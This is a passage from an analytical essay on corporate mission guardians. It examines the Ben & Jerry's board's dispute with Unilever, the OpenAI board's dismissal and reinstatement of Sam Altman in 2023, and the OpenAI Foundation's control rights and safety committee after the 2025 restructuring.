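According to the paper, Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement. Gioino puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Either amount is many times what Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's, but it is hard to say how much of the fall the board caused.

Unilever published disappointing financial results in the same week as the announcement. The article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in the share price reported a drop of up to 6% on 22 July, and its headline blamed rising commodity prices. For a company worth about $150 billion, a 6% drop is $9 billion, nearly all of the loss in question. Gioino reports a fall of 8% over the first week. If the results explain 6 percentage points of that, the other 2 are worth about $3 billion, and a share price can move that much in a week for many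 reasons.

The larger figure is even less reliable as a measure of the board's effect. The six-month period after the announcement ended in January 2022, when Unilever's failed bid for the consumer business of the drugmaker GSK became public and angered many of its investors. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement that September, and the press report that Fried and Reiter cite for it has "GSK debacle" in its headline. The activist investor Nelson Peltz urged Jope to end the boycott, but Peltz's fund targets companies that are already performing badly.

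The states' share sales probably did Unilever little lasting damage. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of the company's value, and other investors bought the shares. The 2022 settlement committed Unilever to at least $25 million over ten years, under 0.02% of its value. Unilever also lost time, paid lawyers and received a great deal of bad publicity, so the board did harm its owner, but the evidence doesn't show that the harm ran to billions of dollars.

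Unilever had accepted the board's authority over the brand in exchange for the right to buy the company, and it could have offered less money or walked away. If investors had never agreed to the arrangement, even a small cost to them could have been unfair.

### The directors' side of the case

The directors had a good argument that the decision was theirs. The agreement expressly lists licensing among the uses of the trademark that the board could block. The charter's mission also includes eliminating injustices in "international communities", which could plausibly cover sales in settlements that much of the world considers illegal.

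Fried and Reiter disagree. The eleven social priorities listed in 2000 concerned matters such as sustainable farming, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk. Ben & Jerry's had sold ice cream in Israel for years, and in 2000 it agreed to help Unilever sell there. Taking a stand on such a divisive conflict also hardly seems nonpartisan. The objection is serious, but it counts more against the board's claim to be pursuing the historical mission than against its separate power over the brand.

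In the directors' view, they used a power Unilever had granted them, and Unilever gave the business away to get around it. They say Unilever then silenced them when they tried to speak about Gaza and, later, about President Trump. Liz Bankowski, who chairs the foundation's trustees, told Marrow that the case was about whether a corporation could withhold funding "when prior commitments and values become inconvenient". Magnum answered that it had only brought Ben & Jerry's governance into line with the agreement and its usual practice.

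Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, claiming they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum alleges that she was abusive and discriminatory as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). If the allegation is true, it would be a reason to have a way to remove a bad guardian, but it would not settle whether Unilever honored the 2000 agreement.

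### Too much power or too little?

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a legal article, reaches the opposite conclusion to Fried and Reiter. It argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is exposed to a parent company that has different motives and too few checks on its behavior. On this view, the board had too little power to do its job, rather than too much.

Both diagnoses are partly right. The board had enough power to start an expensive fight with Unilever but not enough to win it. If it could only have given advice, Unilever would have ignored it, Zinger's license would probably have continued, and investors would have lost nothing. If the board had held a veto over any transfer of the brand, it could have stopped Unilever from giving Zinger the business. Investors might have lost more, but the directors would have got what they wanted, and by Fried and Reiter's standard the arrangement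 would not clearly have failed.

The board's protection from removal was also weaker than it looked. Fried and Reiter describe the directors as fully insulated, yet Magnum removed them within weeks of taking over. Fried and Reiter reply that the directors are contesting the removal in court, and that everyone had treated them as irremovable for more than four years. That is a fair description of those years, but the directors relied on a contract, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls its company through shares it owns. If Castel's ruling stands, the directors cannot enforce most of that contract on the company's behalf, and the chief executive who might do so owes the job to Magnum.

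Fried and Reiter say the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. That seems slightly too strong, because sales in the territories would probably have continued if the board had done nothing. After its decision, sales continued under a permanent owner, without the English trademarks, and Ben & Jerry's lost its chance to refuse a later renewal. The greater damage to the mission came afterwards, when the foundation lost its funding and the independent directors lost their seats. The directors might have foreseen some of this. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

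### What two cases can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. Two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both broke down in public. This record is striking but very short. If every such company had a 50% chance of a breakdown, two out of two would break down 25% of the time, and even with a 30% chance, both would break down 9% of the time.

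Public breakdowns are also much easier to count than quiet successes. If the board's account of the Waterbury plant is accurate, the board protected the mission there and Unilever's investors barely noticed. The two cases also don't show that guardians make worse mistakes than ordinary directors. Unilever's own board answered to investors and still backed the GSK bid. A better test would compare companies with and without guardians over many years, but too few companies have had guardians to make that possible.

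The cases show that guardians can do too much, a risk that people who worry only about weak guardians have tended to overlook. They are also some evidence that, before announcing a decision, a guardian should consider whether it will survive the owner's response.

Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy, a termination clause, would not have suited Ben & Jerry's because Unilever owned every share. It could have met any majority requirement and abolished the board at any time. The agreement might instead have sent disputes about the board's authority to a neutral third party before either side acted. The parties tried something similar over Mittal's choice of charities. The arbitrator settled that question, but within months the two sides were disputing her next choices.

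## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had far more legal power than the Ben & Jerry's board. They controlled the whole company, and no investor could vote them out. On Friday 17 November 2023 they dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

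### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. To raise billions of dollars for computers and staff, it set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could offer stakes to investors and employees while the nonprofit's board kept control (OpenAI, 2019).

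The company capped investors' returns. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. This limit was generous, since a $10 million investment would reach it only after returning $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to lower it in later rounds.

Investors and employees also had to agree that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their entire stake. OpenAI printed this warning in big purple boxes at the start of their paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

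Microsoft became by far the largest investor. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes the terms of its 2023 investment from a court filing by lawyers for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who sued the company in 2024 and lost before a jury in May 2026. Microsoft could earn up to six times the $10 billion it was investing. This $60 billion limit would grow by 20% a year, reaching about $149 billion after five years. Until outside investors had received $261 billion in total, Microsoft would take 49% of OpenAI's profits and the nonprofit 2%.

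The nonprofit fully controlled OpenAI but could expect little of the money for many years. Microsoft had no control over the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use all of OpenAI's technology except AGI. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

### Six directors

A majority of OpenAI's directors could add or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023. Three of the six directors ran the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

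The board had shrunk from eight members in 2019, and the directors could not agree on whom to add. They considered several experts in AI safety. Toner testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman generally preferred people with commercial startup experience and that he contributed to a deadlock.

They also disagreed about who should leave the board. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, because Quora sold a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner thought Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had started to supervise them more actively. That October she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. By her account, Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever found the paper inappropriate and at one point supported asking her to leave.

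Dismissing Altman took four votes on the six-member board, so the three outside directors needed one of his colleagues to join them, and Sutskever did. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported from the trial that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

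The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November. The decision depended on Sutskever, an employee who owned about $4 billion of vested OpenAI equity, according to text messages in the court record.

### Five days in November

On Friday OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to keep his job at the company. He resigned that day, and three more people then left, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

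Microsoft had no warning of the dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he asked directors for specifics but got no clear answers (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft almost immediately planned to hire OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff. Other investors also wanted Altman back, but they could only apply pressure because they had no vote on the directors.

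The directors briefly considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited by the idea but that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. He also recalled that other directors supported the merger more than he did. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly denied this and said she had not arranged the call with Anthropic.

By Sunday Murati was trying to get Altman reinstated. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. It also issued a second statement, accusing Altman of a "lack of transparency" that had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company. The statement was slightly more informative than the first but still gave no examples.

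Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. By Fried and Reiter's count, about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the total eventually passed 750. Murati, whose screenshots had contributed to Altman's dismissal, was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed. He testified that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

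The employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares, and the sale went ahead the following February at nearly three times the previous year's price. During the crisis its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that buying out employees' equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Divided equally among 770 people, the smaller sum would have been about $32 million each. The real division was surely very unequal, and many employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence, but very few could have been indifferent to the company's collapse.

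On Tuesday the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024, but he and Nadella helped rebuild a board that was supposed to be independent of managers and investors. Jurors in Musk's lawsuit saw texts in which the two men discussed who should join it.

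### What the later evidence changed

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the original announcement had accurately described the old board's reasons. It found that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

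WilmerHale also criticized the board for dismissing Altman quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders, and without giving him a chance to respond. The board had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

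OpenAI never published the full report (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders could not check the summary. Taylor and Summers, who made up the committee in charge of the investigation, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. These are reasons to compare the findings with evidence given under oath, though they do not make the findings wrong, and the summary hardly flatters either side.

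That evidence involves safety much more than the summary suggests. In her deposition for Musk's lawsuit, McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- Altman had been slow to help the board add a safety expert.
- He had said that a safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.
- He had not disclosed that a GPT-4 test in India had gone ahead without a joint safety board's review.
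- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.
- He had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.

McCauley's evidence and the law firm's summary can probably both be true. The directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, so they would not know if a product was dangerous. They do not seem to have thought that any particular product was dangerous. The law firm could describe this as a loss of trust, but it was also a safety problem for a board whose job was to make sure AI benefited humanity.

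Toner had said much the same in a 2024 podcast, quoted in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She also complained that he had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, although he claimed to have no financial interest in the company.

Her best-known example, that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, is perhaps one of the weaker ones. OpenAI's staff regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and outside developers had been using its underlying model for months. But Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about not being told, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field. (Zilis had worked with Musk for years, and some of her answers in court differed from her deposition.)

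Some of the evidence against Altman was secondhand. Sutskever had "fully believed" Murati about the GPT-4 Turbo review. He admitted that he had not checked her claim with the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the review had taken place. Murati testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive, but described her own concerns as "completely management related". California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reported that Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board".

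Four people who had worked closely with Altman testified that he had lied to or misled them. The directors therefore had a serious reason to act, though a few weeks of checking would have given them a much stronger case.

### Why legal power was not enough

The board could choose the chief executive, but it could not make anyone work for that person. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's computers and on outside money. Sutskever told the court that without funding there would be no "big computer."

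Microsoft's offer combined these sources of power. Researchers who moved there would have had their old colleagues, plenty of computing power and the use of nearly everything OpenAI had invented. The directors would still have controlled OpenAI and had the right to decide when it had reached AGI, but the company would have had hardly any staff left to build it.

This also undermined the board's most drastic option, which was to let OpenAI be destroyed. When executives told the board that the company would not survive without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever. OpenAI's documents gave this view some support, because the mission was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company, and investors had agreed that their returns would come second to it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. But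 if OpenAI had been destroyed, the same people would probably have built the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them.

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and Microsoft might have balked at paying $25 billion for their equity. The directors could have waited to find out, but that would have put the company at risk, because more than 90% of its staff had threatened to leave.

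The directors' silence after the vote made their bet much worse. They had good reason for secrecy beforehand, since Altman had the influence to block a dismissal he knew about. Once he was dismissed, he and his supporters could speak freely, while the directors asked 770 people to accept a popular leader's removal without giving them evidence. The directors may have worried about lawsuits or exposing colleagues who had confided in them. But they could have described the disputed safety reviews without naming their sources, which would at least have given employees who cared about safety a reason to hesitate before backing Altman.

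The directors also chose an interim chief executive who would not defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to justify the dismissal and was waiting to see which way opinion went, not understanding that her own support was crucial. Murati testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process. Both complaints are fair, but the directors could have found out before dismissing Altman whether Murati would tell the staff about her part in the decision. If she had refused, they could have looked for another successor or delayed the dismissal.

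It was too late by then to reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. When OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's investments, the board could have asked for a second supplier of computing power or a narrower license, though OpenAI might have had to accept less money or grow more slowly.

### Did the board do too much?

Fried and Reiter count the dismissal as a second case of double trouble, after Ben & Jerry's. They argue that the directors "nearly wiped out" the company and its investors. Several facts support this argument. The directors gave the company's largest investor no warning, and at least one director was prepared to see the company fail. Murati told Altman in a text that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

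Still, choosing the chief executive is one of a board's most ordinary tasks, and a profit-seeking board might also dismiss someone it could not trust. The directors did not halt a product, give away the company's technology or refuse to pay investors. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert, testified that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and cannot accept being misled about safety reviews. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume that their version of events was true, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but the general principle is hard to dispute.

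The investors did not lose their money either. The employees' share sale still went ahead at the higher price, and OpenAI quoted Altman as saying the company had not lost a single customer. Investors faced a serious risk and were fortunate that the board backed down, but they had bought their stakes after being warned that the mission could cost them their whole investment.

Other observers could conclude that the board was too weak. It had trouble getting information and enforcing its decisions. Toner testified that she was used to the board not being very well informed, and the directors had to rely on private screenshots to learn what was happening inside the company. McCauley had once been cautiously optimistic that the structure could resist pressure from investors, but it depended on managers keeping the board informed. The best evidence for this view is that the board's most important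 decision was reversed in less than a week.

But the board might have succeeded had it handled the dismissal better. Sutskever thought the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters, and WilmerHale's findings point the same way. The directors seem to have had a sound concern and handled it badly. This is a better explanation than overreach, because most of the harm came from how they acted, and a careful dismissal would not obviously have endangered the company. It is less certain that a careful dismissal would have succeeded, since the employees would still have had their share sale to protect and Microsoft would still have had the computers.

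### Did the dismissal make OpenAI less safe?

Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". Fried was more definite in an interview with Gioino, saying that the board seemed to have harmed safety overall. He pointed out that Altman kept his job, while the directors who cared about safety lost their seats and leading researchers who shared their concerns later left.

Testimony from Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, supports him. She said the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded her team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Members could look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell found none that let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without that work.

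These are real losses, but some might have happened without the dismissal. Campbell had watched OpenAI become more commercial over several years. Before the dismissal, Altman had already resisted adding a safety expert to the board and had tried to remove two of its outside directors. If the four directors had not dismissed him, they might still have lost their majority, but more quietly.

The departures are also ambiguous evidence. Fried and Reiter include Murati among the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety, but she described her complaints as about management and led the campaign to bring Altman back. She and Sutskever both went on to found AI companies and may have taken their safety work with them, in which case OpenAI lost more safety work than the world did. According to Gioino, neither gave their new company a mission guardian. The events of 2023 may have discouraged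 them, though founders have other reasons to want control.

Some later changes favored the mission. In March 2024 the new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on OpenAI's mission. After the company restructured in 2025, its directors had to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security matters, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). Paul Christiano, one of the safety experts the old board had considered before the dismissal, now sits on the nonprofit's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. State attorneys general had pressed for the safety duty, so the old directors deserve little credit for it.

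None of this measures whether OpenAI's products became more dangerous. The best-supported conclusion, which is narrower than Fried's, is that the dismissal led to the departure of most of the directors who had challenged Altman over safety, and that for at least a year OpenAI had fewer people whose main job was safety.

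## The OpenAI Foundation after the 2025 restructuring

After Altman returned in November 2023, the nonprofit's new board still had full legal control of OpenAI. A year later it was preparing to give that control up. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change its plan. In October 2025 they accepted a plan that kept the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the for-profit company, which became OpenAI Group PBC.

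### The plan to end nonprofit control

In February 2022, well before his dismissal, Altman sent Microsoft plans to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from formal control, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Musk's lawsuit. The stated reason was tax law, which bars an American charity from operating for private benefit. A charity that controls a business with large outside investors risks breaking that rule.

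By then, the nonprofit had little left except control of the for-profit company. It had moved all of its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property to that company after setting it up in 2019.

In late 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer supervise. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and spend the proceeds on charity. OpenAI said it needed conventional shares to raise enough money to develop advanced AI. The plan would have made the nonprofit very rich. It would also have let the PBC's directors weigh safety against returns, as Delaware law allows, and only stockholders could have replaced those directors.

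Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan on 9 October 2024, when it was known only from a news report. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Former OpenAI employees were among those behind the Not For Private Gain campaign, which urged both officials to stop the conversion.

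Musk asked a federal court to block the restructuring. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined for the time being. But according to Fortune (2025), she said the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holder must use for a particular charitable purpose.

OpenAI gave way in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. This explanation is plausible because either official could have taken OpenAI to court and delayed its fundraising, though Jennings had an obvious interest in claiming credit. The attorneys general seem to have done more to preserve the nonprofit's control than its own directors, who had been prepared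 to give it up.

### What the Foundation can do

The two states and OpenAI spent nearly six more months negotiating the terms. Bonta's office signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025) with the nonprofit on 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. Both officials required commitments from OpenAI in return.

The Foundation exercises most of its control through a special class of shares, called Class N. The California agreement gives it these powers:

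| Subject | The Foundation's power |
|---|---|
| Directors | It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them |
| Mission | It can veto any change to the mission in the company's charter |
| Sale | It can veto a sale of the company or of material assets |
| Voting shares | It can veto more Class N shares and most other new shares that vote on directors |
| Governance | It can veto changes to the governance guidelines, and charter or bylaw changes that single out the Class N shares for harm |
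| Safety | Its Safety and Security Committee approves the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt releases |
| Resources | It can use the company's research, models and staff free of charge, as far as its mission reasonably requires |

The power to appoint directors matters most, because the directors choose the chief executive. Most of the vetoes protect that power. Without them, the company could sell its important assets to another business or issue enough new voting shares to outvote the Foundation. The Foundation owns the shares that carry its rights, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board had to rely on a contract with the owner.

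The Foundation's right to resources could help it avoid the problems of the Ben & Jerry's directors and OpenAI's old board, who depended on managers for information and had hardly anyone to carry out their decisions. The Foundation could ask for engineers and computing power to test a model itself. If the company objected, the Foundation's board would have the final say on what its mission reasonably required.

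The Foundation has its Class N powers only as long as it keeps the shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell its controlling shares, but the California agreement lets the OpenAI Foundation's board decide whether to sell. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The notice gives the attorney general time to sue, but the agreement does not provide a veto.

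The restructuring also ended the nonprofit board's power to decide alone when OpenAI had achieved AGI, a decision that would have limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. An independent panel must now verify any such announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. This makes it harder for the board to use the AGI decision either to escape an inconvenient contract or to protect the mission.

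Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing supplier, which should weaken the kind of pressure that defeated the board in 2023. But OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, so the two companies remain closely tied.

### Safety decisions without investors

OpenAI's charter exempts safety and security from the balancing that Delaware law requires of a PBC's directors. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The rule also binds members of the Safety and Security Committee.

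In the earlier example, a company's safety researchers want another year to test a finished model. A director of an ordinary PBC could vote to release it immediately because a delay would cost investors $20 billion, and the law would probably protect that vote. An OpenAI director who voted for the same reason would violate the company's charter, and anyone entitled to sue could use the meeting's minutes as evidence.

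The same director could still vote for the release by reasoning about the mission alone. OpenAI's 2018 charter, whose principles the PBC has promised to follow, says the organization must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. A director who believes this can argue, perhaps correctly, that a year's delay would put a less careful rival in front. But the charter also promises that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. Directors have a lot of freedom, though, to decide how close and how careful a rival is.

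The directors also have to decide which questions are about safety and security. Few people would dispute that a test for dangerous capabilities is a safety question, but a product's launch date, the minimum age of its users or the budget for safety research could be described as business decisions with some effect on safety. A board that wanted to consider investors' interests could try to define safety and security narrowly.

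The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over products. The company has to give it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, so it can be stricter than OpenAI's published safety policy without rewriting it first. If the committee wanted the extra year of testing, it could order the delay, a far less drastic step than dismissing the chief executive, as the directors did in 2023.

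Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. This access is an improvement, because the old board learned about disputed safety reviews from private screenshots.

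The committee's authority comes from a September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board and from the contract with the company. The Foundation must notify the California attorney general before materially changing that authority, but, as with the Class N shares, it can proceed unless someone stops it in court.

Critics also noticed that OpenAI's nonprofit had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. Earlier filings described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return. The new filing also left out the phrase about financial return. Fried told Gioino that losing "safely" was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

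He is probably right about the legal effect. The mission that binds the directors is the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the California agreement left unchanged. The new wording in the tax filing also matches what OpenAI's charter has said since 2018. But the filing is one of the few places where a charity tells the public its purpose every year, so dropping a promise about safety from it does nothing to reassure people who suspect commercial drift.

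### Shares instead of a cap on returns

At the restructuring, the Foundation received about 26% of the company's equity and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

The restructuring ended OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, because returns on ordinary shares have no upper limit. Under the cap, the nonprofit was entitled to whatever remained after investors had reached their limits. The Foundation now shares in returns from the start, but investors keep sharing in them however large they grow.

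A simplified example shows who gains. Suppose the limits under the old arrangement added up to $300 billion, and the nonprofit received nothing until investors had been paid that amount. Compare this with a fixed 26% of everything the company ever pays out:

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
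| $500 billion | $200 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The shares and the cap pay the nonprofit the same when the total is about $405 billion. The nonprofit gets more from the shares below that total and more from the cap above it. The difference becomes enormous if AGI creates as much wealth as OpenAI's founders thought possible, which is the case the cap mainly existed for.

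This comparison makes the old arrangement look somewhat better than it was. According to the U.S. District Court, Microsoft's cap was due to rise every year from January 2025 and would have passed $900 billion after fifteen years, so the nonprofit might have waited a very long time for profits above the cap. The warrant could also return part of the difference to the Foundation if the company grows enough. But the restructuring removed the cap, beyond which investors had nothing to gain from extra risk, so the Foundation must now use its control to restrain risks that the cap would have helped discourage.

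New investment has since diluted the Foundation's stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). The round valued the company at $730 billion before the investment and $852 billion after it. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares and nothing else changed its holding, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth about $190 billion. The dilution does not weaken the Foundation's control, because its Class N shares let it choose the directors regardless of its financial stake.

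### The same people on both boards

A guardian's powers do little good if the people who hold them also run the company. Fried and Reiter point out that the Foundation appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. If that board approves a risky launch, the Foundation's directors can review the decision, but nearly all of them will have taken part in it.

The Delaware terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not also sit on the company's board. Two directors can ask awkward questions and record their objections, but the rest can outvote them. Even on the committee, the agreements require only the chair to come from outside the company's board.

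Directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards learn early about new models, contracts and problems, and they can settle disagreements before they turn into a public fight. But Kolter's position suggests that a guardian can get most of the information without shared directors, since he is allowed to attend the company's board meetings without voting.

California addresses divided loyalties mainly through training. Directors who sit on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to each, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they don't work for OpenAI and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who qualifies. These rules may keep out directors with obvious conflicts, but they do not make the Foundation independent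 of the company.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. This overlooks the firing of Altman in 2023, when the board tried to do so as forcefully as a board can. His criticism is harder to reject as a description of the board since then, because that board was willing to give up control in 2024.

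Fried expects little drama from the current directors, whom he describes as Altman's choices, but worries about their successors. He and Reiter argue that the restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another crisis like the one in 2023, because investors still cannot remove the Foundation's directors or overrule them. Weissman and Fried disagree about which failure is more likely, but a board that appoints its own members could plausibly suffer both at different times. Its directors might be too close to managers for ten years, then be replaced by people with strong views and no experience of running the company.

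Even a conscientious director would have another reason to hesitate, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. If the year's delay reduced the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion on paper, which would pay for a great deal of medical research or work on AI safety. The directors would have to weigh a definite loss to the charity's grants against an uncertain reduction in risk.

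Like Hershey's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation depends heavily on one company's stock. The trustees could not sell all of theirs without giving up control, but the Foundation can sell all its ordinary shares and keep control through its Class N shares. It could do this gradually and buy other investments, and a stock market listing would make the sales much simpler. Diversifying would make a costly safety decision easier for the Foundation, though other stockholders would then bear more of the cost.

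### Who can enforce the mission

If the Foundation's directors neglect their duty, the attorneys general are the most likely to intervene. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, though only Delaware voters elect the attorney general.

Senior people from the company must be available to meet the California attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available twice a year. Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that the office of Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, would also monitor OpenAI quarterly, and that she said she would sue if necessary.

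California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine a proposed change of control or mission. The 21 days start only once the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, so it cannot use up the time with an incomplete notice. Disputes about the agreement go to a state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

An attorney general has legal power over the nonprofit and no OpenAI shares to protect, but also has the state's economy to consider. The California agreement praises OpenAI for creating thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit for the state, and commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. In the Hershey case, too, an attorney general's concern for a charity was hard to separate from his concern for local jobs. A state that wants OpenAI to expand may hesitate to slow it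 down, and a newly elected attorney general may care less about AI than the last one did.

Musk's lawsuit raised the question of whether a donor can step in when these officials do not. He had given about $38 million to OpenAI and accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI (2025) asked for a ruling without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to enforce a charitable trust and that no such trust existed.

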